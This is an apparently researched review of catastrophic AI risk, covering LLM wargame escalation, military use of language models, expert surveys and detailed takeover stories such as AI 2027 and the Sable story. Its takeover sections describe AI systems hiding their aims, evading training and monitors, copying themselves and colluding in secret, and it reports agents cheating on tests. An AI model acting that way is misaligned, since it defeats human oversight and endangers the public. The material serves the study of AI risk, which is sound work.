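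Random accidents added to the totals. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level option, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. A side reached strategic nuclear war three times, twice through such accidents, both affecting GPT-5.2, and once because Gemini chose it deliberately. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents across the 21 games and objects that Payne's totals mix them with the models' own choices. Payne explains the two accidents in his text, but a reader who sees only the table would think that GPT-5.2 was the most willing to destroy cities.

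*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small test of how much the rules affect the outcome. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, let AI players on two sides of a border dispute set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after one side received more nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players fought a nuclear war. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell whether the stated objective or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

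*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that two simple changes to an earlier wargame greatly reduced escalation. A tendency to escalate that depends this much on the set-up is easier to correct than a fixed one, but later changes to the set-up could also more easily bring it back by accident.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more weight on the models' training data. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express doubts in private. A model trained on public text would therefore learn mostly from the threats. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models provide evidence about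 models but very little about how human leaders would behave.

So we can't use these experiments to estimate how likely AI is to start a war. They are better evidence that a model can recommend extreme measures when its instructions make losing seem unbearable. This matters outside the laboratory because, as Rivera and colleagues point out, real military users would also give a model goals and historical background. A general who asks a model for a plan to win a war is giving it an objective, much as League and Dawson did in their third version.

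### Do people follow the machine?

A model's bad advice is dangerous only if someone acts on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries would do this in a military setting. Participants tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from either an AI system or a human analyst.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate their ability. Task difficulty, self-confidence and descriptions of the adviser as highly competent also made a difference. If the pattern holds in armed forces, officers who take a short introductory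 course could trust AI more than those who take none.

But the participants were members of the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the public with people at the US Military Academy, which trains army officers, and finds the military group less prone to automation bias and better at judging when to rely on AI. The paper describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population. They are encouraging for armed forces that train their staff well, but the experiment did not test decisions about whether a nuclear attack was under way. The paper also warns that automation bias is only one of the risks. If senior commanders adopted a flawed system or set rules that left operators no room to question it, an operator's good judgement would not help much.

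In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts checked every target independently. If the officers' account is right, people approved every strike but mostly accepted the software's choice of targets. Lavender was not a language model, but anyone reviewing a language model's suggestions in a war would face the same time pressure.

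### Language models in the armed forces in 2026

The US Department of Defense was testing five language models for military planning by July 2023, according to a Bloomberg report that Rivera and colleagues cite. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir software, in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It later reported that commanders were using Claude during strikes on Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The newspaper did not claim in either report that Claude could order a strike.

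By then, Anthropic and the Pentagon were disputing what the military could do with the model. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Fully autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Anthropic argued that current AI was not reliable enough for this. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

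In March 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws, which allowed the government to keep its products out of military contracts. Anthropic challenged both decisions in court:

- In August, a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on one of them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found the decision to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements.
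- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges were divided two to one, and Anthropic has since challenged the ruling.

The Pentagon told MeriTalk that it has stopped using Anthropic's products. Neither ruling decided whether the armed forces may use AI in fully autonomous weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

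Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon feared loss of life if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the appeals court found this fear reasonable. That fear is reasonable only if troops would be relying on the model at that moment. Removing Claude showed that the Pentagon can give up one company's model when others are available, but giving up such models altogether during a war could be much harder.

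### Who may launch, and who advises

The strongest objection to the nuclear scenario is that no country is known to let AI launch nuclear weapons, and a chatbot that recommends a strike in a war game has no means of carrying one out. American policy in 2022 was to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made a similar commitment the same year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them.

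These commitments are political statements, and other countries have had trouble making them more binding. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 called for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems, but no nuclear-armed state supported it. The site, not a strong source, also cites a *South China Morning Post* report that Russia, China and the United States discussed an agreement in Shenzhen in November 2026. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* reports that India, which has nuclear weapons, told a UN committee in October that people should make any decision to use them.

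Some governments may also see an advantage in giving up control. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy might doubt that a president would retaliate and risk the destruction of his own cities, but a machine that retaliates automatically would remove that doubt. It would also remove the chance for someone like Petrov to stop a mistake. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed its leaders.

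Even if every government keeps its promise to leave launch decisions to humans, that rule does not cover the advice those humans receive. Suppose an AI system tells a president that an attack is under way with 98% confidence, offers three responses and recommends one. The president has six minutes to decide and no other analysis. A human makes the decision, as the rule requires, but nearly everything the president knows about the attack comes from the system. Rivera and colleagues argue more generally that leaders who carry out an AI agent's military proposals with little thought in effect leave the agent in charge.

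This reply is convincing about how little the promises cover, but it doesn't establish that AI advice would be worse than the advice leaders get now. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. Presidents have depended on computers and a few advisers for decades, and a well-designed AI system could warn them about a doubtful signal. Leaders considering a nuclear strike also have strong reasons to hesitate that an official refusing a benefit claim does not have.

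Much therefore depends on whether officers can still check the original data, as they did in 1979, and have time to do so. *AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Association, 2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. One such safeguard would be to keep at least one warning channel that no AI system filters. Commanders could also test officers with false alarms during exercises, and governments could plan their forces to survive an attack so that they don't need to respond within minutes.

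The evidence for this scenario is strongest in conventional war, where armed forces already use AI to suggest targets and some reviewers reportedly spend only seconds on each. It is weaker for nuclear war, since there is no public record of an AI system's advice bringing a country close to a launch. A large nuclear war could easily kill many millions of people, though it would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, a question the research institute RAND has analysed separately.

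## What do the detailed stories of AI takeover and extinction claim, and are they feasible?

An accidental war could happen even if no AI system had aims of its own. In a takeover story, AI systems gain control of institutions, industry or weapons against people's wishes, and in many of these stories nearly everyone then dies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that experts mostly describe the risk of extinction vaguely and rarely explain how today's systems could come to pose it. Several writers have tried to explain this step by step.

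### Good behaviour as a strategy

In the second scenario of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, developers train a system in the ordinary way, trying out a huge number of ways for it to behave and keeping the ones that score well. Some of the behaviors they try might amount to seeking influence for its own sake, and Christiano counts control of armies as influence. These behaviors would score well too, because doing a good job is a good way to gain influence.

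Testing may not remove such systems, because if developers give more power to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way to get power. People could automate the monitoring, but training might produce influence-seeking monitors as well. The systems also do useful work throughout the economy, and people fix the small failures as they come up, so there may never be a medium-sized failure to warn them of a larger one.

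The turning point comes when society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Before then, a system that misbehaved would lose its position, but afterwards it has more to gain from controlling whatever is left. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack makes a few systems fail, which pushes others into conditions their training never covered, and frightened people make matters worse. The survivors can't remove the AI systems because the systems are too capable. In a quieter version, military leaders find that an order is ignored.

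Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, besides the one narrow goal that developers intend. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it became capable of seeking influence. The rest of his story depends on whether influence-seeking develops first.

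Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's wording let readers overlook the story's ending, in which AI controls robot armies that humanity cannot defeat. Christiano agreed that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He still thought talk of armies could mislead, because people would probably lose control before AI could beat a united humanity in open war.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a story in 2023 about how companies could teach AI to hide its misbehaviour. In the story, customer-service systems misbehave, companies penalise them, and the problem seems to go away. Later systems get open-ended jobs, such as designing a car that outsells its rivals. Some of them fake data or steal money, and the companies again penalise whatever they catch.

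An AI system that loses reward whenever people discover a theft could learn not to steal, or it could learn to steal only when nobody will ever find out, which rewards planning further and further ahead. Eventually, defeating humanity might be the surest way to avoid punishment. Karnofsky imagines an argument inside an AI company, where one employee cites the falling number of incidents as proof of safety. A colleague replies that the number would also fall if the systems were getting better at hiding. The company carries on because its competitors would. In the story, AI systems come to run companies and then countries, and people either die, by accident or because they are a nuisance, or survive but lose power.

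A reader objected that nobody needs to give a trading system the ability to hack, that engineers could separate making a plan from carrying it out, and that a bank would notice missing money. Karnofsky replied that such precautions are slower than giving an AI a web browser and letting it do the job. Developers now routinely give agents tools and internet access, which supports his point. But the reader was right that victims notice, as Hugging Face did.

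METR warned of the same training effect in 2025, and monitoring has not become easier since. According to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, OpenAI said its Astra model was better at sanitising its chain of thought. When METR and AISI found systems cheating, the cheating helped them complete the task they were working on, and none of this shows that a system has learned to wait for years.

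### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, put dates on a takeover. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster. They and their co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and has two endings. The one that ends in extinction runs as follows:

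- Early 2026: OpenBrain uses AI in its own research and improves its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI.
- January 2027: A new model, Agent-2, triples the pace. Safety staff find that if it escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. They don't know whether it would want to.
- Autumn 2027: Agent-4 has aims of its own and hides them. A committee of officials and managers sees evidence of this, but narrowly votes to carry on because China is close behind.
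- Late 2027 onwards: Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims. Agent-5 wins the government's trust. American and Chinese AI systems then negotiate a peace agreement that serves the systems' own aims.
- 2030: Robots run an economy that no longer needs people, and AI uses biological weapons to kill almost everyone.

Hindustan Times puts the killing in the mid-2030s, several years later than the story does. In the other ending, the committee slows down, discovers that Agent-4 has been deceiving its developers, and replaces it with systems that people can understand better. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the race to extinction the only realistic path because the slower one contains "wildly optimistic miracles".

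The story moves quickly because AI speeds up AI research. If AI made algorithmic research 100 times faster, five years of human work would take 18.25 days. Researchers would also reach diminishing returns and physical limits sooner, as the authors point out. Early parts of this have happened. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. But writing code is only part of research, and a claim that discovery is three times faster would need separate evidence.

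A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 says that 2027 was the team's single most likely year for human-level AI at the time of publication, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The team also thought that AI abilities could plausibly grow about five times faster or slower during 2027 than in the story. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed.

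In early 2026, the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of their qualitative predictions had held up. At that pace, something due 24 months after publication would arrive after about 37 months. This is a respectable record, but it covers the easiest part of the forecast. Predictions about computing power and test scores are little help in judging whether a model will hide its aims or whether officials will ignore the evidence.

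A blogger and physicist known as titotal attacked the calculations behind the dates in June 2025. One method used the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In one version of the model, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the total time for every later doubling, however many there are, is:

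5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

AI can therefore do tasks of unlimited length within 50 months, almost regardless of where it starts. Suppose the target is a task that takes a person 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

| Starting task length | Months to target if doublings speed up | Months to target if every doubling takes five months |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 38 | 66 |
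| One second | 46 | 126 |

When doublings speed up, starting with an AI 3,600 times weaker delays reaching the target by only about nine months, compared with nearly five years when they don't. The date therefore depends far more on the assumption that progress will accelerate than on the data about current systems. Lifland accepted several of titotal's criticisms and corrected the model, but defended that assumption. It may well be right, but the model's precise dates were not independent evidence for it.

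The story's feasibility depends less on its timetable than on the committee's vote, because a slower race would still end badly if people ignored the same evidence. In September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both said the industry needed to control its pace, which is more caution than OpenBrain's managers show. But Anthropic's first commitment was to let in outside evaluators, and it did not include slowing its own work.

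### The AI called Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), with a more sudden start. A company runs its new AI, Sable, on an enormous number of chips for one night to try to solve famous mathematical problems. Sable reasons partly in a form that people cannot read. It realises that further training could change its aims and arranges its thinking so that the training leaves them intact.

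The company then sells access to Sable, and its copies in many businesses secretly cooperate. Sable gets a copy of itself out of the company's control, acquires money and persuades people to work for it. It later releases a disease that leaves humanity dependent on AI for treatments and labour. Once machines no longer need people, a more powerful successor uses up the Earth's resources, and nobody survives.

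In a review, Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, argued that the book relies on a rapid jump in ability but offers little argument for one. If abilities grow gradually, people can study weaker systems and correct their mistakes before meeting a system that could defeat them. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument doesn't need a jump, because people must eventually rely on a system that could defeat them, and no earlier test will have quite matched that situation. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, largely accepted the danger but found the Sable story needlessly dramatic.

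Harms's reply defends the book's general argument well but the story less well. Sable goes undetected because it becomes dangerous in one night, before anyone has experience of a system like it. If the change had been slower, Sable's weaker predecessors would probably have tried some of the same things and failed where people could see them, much as the agents of 2026 did.

Critics also dispute the final steps of these stories. Yudkowsky has long used microscopic machines as an example of what a superintelligence might build. In 2023 titotal reviewed the research on building such machines from diamond-like materials and found only a few early steps, a long way from anything that could copy itself. titotal argued that even a clever designer would need years of slow experiments, because calculation cannot replace them all. Defenders answered that bacteria already show that microscopic machines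 can copy themselves, and that the example was only meant to illustrate one possibility. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to playing a top chess program, where anyone can predict that the program will win without being able to predict its moves.

The chess comparison assumes that an AI would be as dominant in the world as a chess program is on the board. Chess has complete information and fixed rules, so a program can practise millions of games without acting in the physical world. An AI that needed laboratories, deliveries and human helpers would give people more chances to notice it. Titotal's objection is therefore a reason to think a quick, invisible takeover is less likely, but it does not rule out a takeover.

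Amodei has objected that takeover stories contain a hidden assumption that AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion of his essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader replies that people have argued carefully for this conclusion rather than quietly assuming it. That describes the literature fairly, but the conclusion itself is harder to reconcile with the behavior of the Hugging Face agents, which interfered with one another's work and sometimes disagreed about whether to attack.

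An expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* classes both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book as stories of quick extinction rather than gradual disempowerment. The two categories overlap in *AI 2027*, where more than two years pass between the committee's vote and the killing, and during that time people willingly let AI run their government and economy.

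### Could agents take over the internet?

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published a warning about a nearer and smaller catastrophe. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under common control. Amodei put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, although the Los Angeles Times reported it as "billions". The damage he described would exceed the MIT survey's US$100 billion threshold for a catastrophe, but it would not be existential.

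He extrapolates from the attack on Hugging Face. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes him as saying that a swarm with "greater capabilities but a similar level of misalignment" could have caused catastrophic damage. Franzen adds that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had already used an old German programmers' wiki to exchange messages without permission, and that researchers later found at least ten more websites used this way.

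A takeover would also require the agents to break into many different kinds of system, keep control after people noticed, and find enough computing power to keep running. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports security experts' doubts about this. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent endless plots if they don't have to show how one step leads to the next. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because its networks and technologies are so varied. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice.

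Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs its operator little to keep going, but AI agents need models and computing power. A company can cut off agents that use its commercial model, and anyone running a free model has to pay for the computers. At an assumed dollar an hour each, a million agents would cost US$24 million a day. Lee's point is weaker if a small group of agents can direct many more hijacked machines, since a thousand agents would cost only US$24,000 a day. It is also weaker if agents take over an AI company's own computers, as OpenAI's agents briefly did.

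Sabin notes that the Hugging Face agents were in a hacking test with their safety filters off. But Amodei also worries about unreleased models, which companies will keep testing.

Other experts thought serious damage was already possible. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. This is easier to believe than control of the whole internet, and it could still cut off electricity, water or payments for many people. Amodei's forecast covers March to September 2027, so readers will soon be able to check it.

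### Which steps have happened

The stories share many of their steps, and the early ones have more evidence behind them than the late ones.

| Step | Stories | State in late 2026 | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI breaks rules or deceives people to complete a task | All five | Observed | Tests by METR and AISI, and the Hugging Face attack |
| Agents cooperate without permission | *AI 2027*, Sable, Amodei | Observed | About 1,200 agents on a hidden message board |
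| AI speeds up AI research | Karnofsky, *AI 2027* | Partly observed | AI writes most code at leading companies, but people still direct the research |
| AI resists shutdown or tries to copy itself | *AI 2027*, Sable | Partly observed | Laboratory tests |
| AI keeps running for months without its developer's consent | Sable, Amodei | Assumed | Agents have escaped for days, on computers that people could switch off |
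| AI hides a long-term aim through training and testing | Christiano, Karnofsky, *AI 2027*, Sable | Assumed | Known deception has mostly served short tasks |
| AI runs industry or armies without people | Christiano, Karnofsky, *AI 2027*, Sable | Assumed | No such system exists |
| AI kills nearly everyone | *AI 2027*, Sable; possible in Karnofsky | Assumed | None |

An "assumed" step may still happen. A well-hidden aim would be hard to observe, so the lack of evidence for that step is less reassuring than the lack of evidence for an economy run by robots, which nobody could overlook.

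### RAND's study of extinction

Most of the stories describe the killing only briefly. Three RAND researchers examined that step in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, one of the three, explains the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

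They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it.

| Route | Finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Extinction very unlikely | Even all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would leave survivors and usable farmland |
| Engineered disease | Plausible, but extremely difficult | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too |
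| Ordinary climate change | Not an extinction threat | People could move, if necessary to the poles |
| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Possible, but extremely difficult | Production would have to be huge and escape international monitoring |

A disease could be the worst disaster in history and still fall far short of causing extinction. If it killed 99.99% of people, more than 800,000 would remain alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. To prevent recovery, the disease and whatever followed it would have to leave fewer than about one person in a million alive.

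The finding about the gases was surprising. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of the most powerful ones, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team's starting hypothesis therefore did not fully hold. Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, but not impossible.

The team decided that an AI would need four capabilities, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

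- It must set itself the objective of causing extinction.
- It must control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It must persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing for long enough.
- It must be able to keep going without people, because finishing the job would take further work after society collapsed.

The AI systems in the Sable story and in the extinction ending of *AI 2027* have all the practical capabilities on RAND's list. In both, machines can replace human labour before the killing is complete. Amodei's swarm would lack at least the last capability, because it would depend on power stations and data centres that people keep running. The list therefore supports the order of events in the more careful stories, but it also shows how much they depend on assumptions.

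The list is harder to reconcile with stories in which no human or machine wants people dead. Vermeer says none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. But MIRI describes people dying from the waste heat of multiplying machinery, Critch describes automated companies using up the drinking water and oxygen, and Karnofsky compares humanity to the animal species that people have wiped out without malice.

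Much of this disagreement comes from different starting points. The RAND team began with today's world, where people run the factories and would respond to a threat, so an AI would have to aim at extinction and overcome their resistance. In the side-effect stories, AI already controls industry across the planet and people can no longer stop it. Such an AI could kill everyone while pursuing some other goal, for example if the waste from its factories contained enough of the greenhouse gases RAND considered. RAND's finding is therefore a strong argument against the idea that a malfunction could suddenly wipe out humanity, but it does not cover what would happen after a complete loss of control.

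Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* similarly replies that an AI that had taken control could spend as long as it liked finding the communities that had isolated themselves. This answers RAND's main objection to the disease route, but it assumes the hardest part, which is gaining and keeping control. It also doesn't explain why the AI would pursue the last few survivors, since an AI with that much time and power might see no more reason to do that than to protect them.

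The study considered only three kinds of threat, so it cannot rule out others that nobody has thought of. Vermeer also thinks developers could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities without intending to. He still opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is very uncertain. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics, all of which would help against catastrophes whether or not AI caused them.

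### Deliberate misuse

Many experts worry more about people using AI to attack other people. A human attacker already has a motive, so these scenarios don't require the AI to develop one, which is the least certain step in most takeover stories. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats biological and other weapons of mass destruction as a risk from people deliberately using a capable model. The Los Angeles Times points out that even in RAND's account of a biological attack, people oversee the attack and carry it out.

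The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. In September 2026, according to Sabin, researchers at Google and Anthropic described several new cases of governments and criminals using groups of agents to automate their attacks. The evidence is much less clear for biological weapons. Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with research on making a virus more harmful, but such research can also help develop vaccines. In a randomised trial of 153 novices, published in 2026, those who had language models from mid-2025 were not significantly more likely to complete a series of laboratory tasks than those who had only the internet.

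Misuse of AI could cause mass death more directly than a takeover, but it is less likely to cause extinction. Few attackers want everyone dead, including themselves and their own side, and one who did would still have to reach isolated survivors, the problem RAND describes. However, a war or epidemic started by people could provide the shock in Christiano's scenario if society already depended on AI systems that would take advantage of it.

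The defences also differ. An AI company can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them, but this does nothing about a model with aims of its own. It doesn't always stop human attackers either. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said that in a number of cases people blocked by Claude's safeguards moved to open-source models, which they could run without the company's permission.

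## How likely do experts think the scenarios are?

In surveys that cover scenarios separately, experts tend to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI pursuing its own goals. Their probability estimates vary widely, partly because the surveys cover different outcomes. A single figure for "AI catastrophe" obscures these differences, so surveys with a separate question for each scenario are usually more informative.

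### Surveys of separate scenarios

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published an early survey comparing scenarios in 2021, with responses from 75 researchers in AI safety and governance. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had contributed to an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios included takeover by a superintelligence, the two failures in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, war and deliberate misuse. No scenario stood out as the most likely. The researchers disagreed, and most were very unsure of their own answers.

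Respondents had to assume that the catastrophe had occurred, so their answers don't show how likely any scenario is. If a scenario accounts for 20% of the risk, its probability is 1% for someone who puts the total risk at 5%, but 10% for someone who puts it at 50%. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and asks how concerned they are about particular scenarios over the next thirty years. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the share of researchers who thought each scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern.

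| Scenario | Share concerned |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups gain powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers use AI to control people, or inequality grows | 69% to 72% each |
| A powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

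Concern about a scenario can reflect its severity as well as its likelihood, so it can't be read as a probability. A researcher might worry about deepfakes because they are already common, and about engineered viruses because a single one could kill millions. Still, the gap in concern between dangerous groups and badly set goals is at least 23 percentage points, which is too large to ignore. Nearly half the researchers were seriously concerned about badly set goals, so that worry is not confined to a small group of campaigners.

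Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern when they could answer in their own words, though others may still worry about it.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent estimates. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland consulted 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

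The experts considered 24 risks, but estimated the severity only of those they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this twice, once assuming "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

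Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows misalignment and the five risks with the highest expected severity. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
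| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" means people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from what an AI system can do, whether through misuse, misalignment or an accident. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations, and all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

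The paper clip machine fits best under misalignment. The government that cannot overrule its software fits best under "loss of human agency", which includes handing key decisions to AI. The estimate for that category with mitigations must lie between 5% and 10%, because the category is not among the five risks that remained above 10%. But it also includes people losing confidence or mental skills in their private lives, so the estimate is not specific to governments losing control.

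The study's definition of a catastrophe covers more than a million deaths, losses of more than US$100 billion, and comparable damage to democracy or privacy, so press accounts that mention only the deaths misreport it. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", although it gives the full definition further down. The experts did not estimate the chance of a million deaths separately, and some may have been thinking mostly of very expensive cyberattacks.

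Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of catastrophe may not be equally bad. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

The percentages for the five most severe risks total 89.9%, but they should not be added together because the risks overlap. For example, a single biological attack using AI could count as a weapon, a dangerous capability and the result of a race between companies. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5% if the smaller risks occurred only when the largest did, and about 63% if all five were independent. The study's press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026) includes the researchers' warning against combining the figures.

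The sample probably pushed the estimates up. Experts chose which risks to rate, and people often specialise in a risk because it worries them. The number who claimed relevant knowledge of a risk ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. Only nine experts worked for a leading AI company. The confidence intervals reflect how much the average might vary with a different group of similar experts, but they don't correct for a tendency the whole group shares.

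The lowest estimates also look high. Even with mitigations, the experts gave exposure to toxic content more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Perhaps some of them were thinking of a broad breakdown of public trust. A few very high answers can also raise an average, and Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes. The ranking of the risks is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

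The estimates under mitigation are useful mainly because they show that experts thought ordinary measures could roughly halve several of the largest risks. But the instructions did not name any policies, so one expert might have imagined a strict licensing law while another imagined voluntary tests.

Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to choose their top three concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th in expected severity. Experts may see overreliance as a common problem that rarely becomes a disaster by itself, which would fit the housing ministry's early years.

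### One number for extinction or disempowerment

AI Impacts' best-known question, quoted earlier, combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. In the December 2024 survey, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%, according to Portfolio. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The mean is higher than the median because some answers are very high. If five people answer 0%, 2%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the median is 10% and the mean is 18.4%. Neither average represents a shared expert view, since answers to AI Impacts' 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

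The median doubled from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer with round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from one popular answer to the next.

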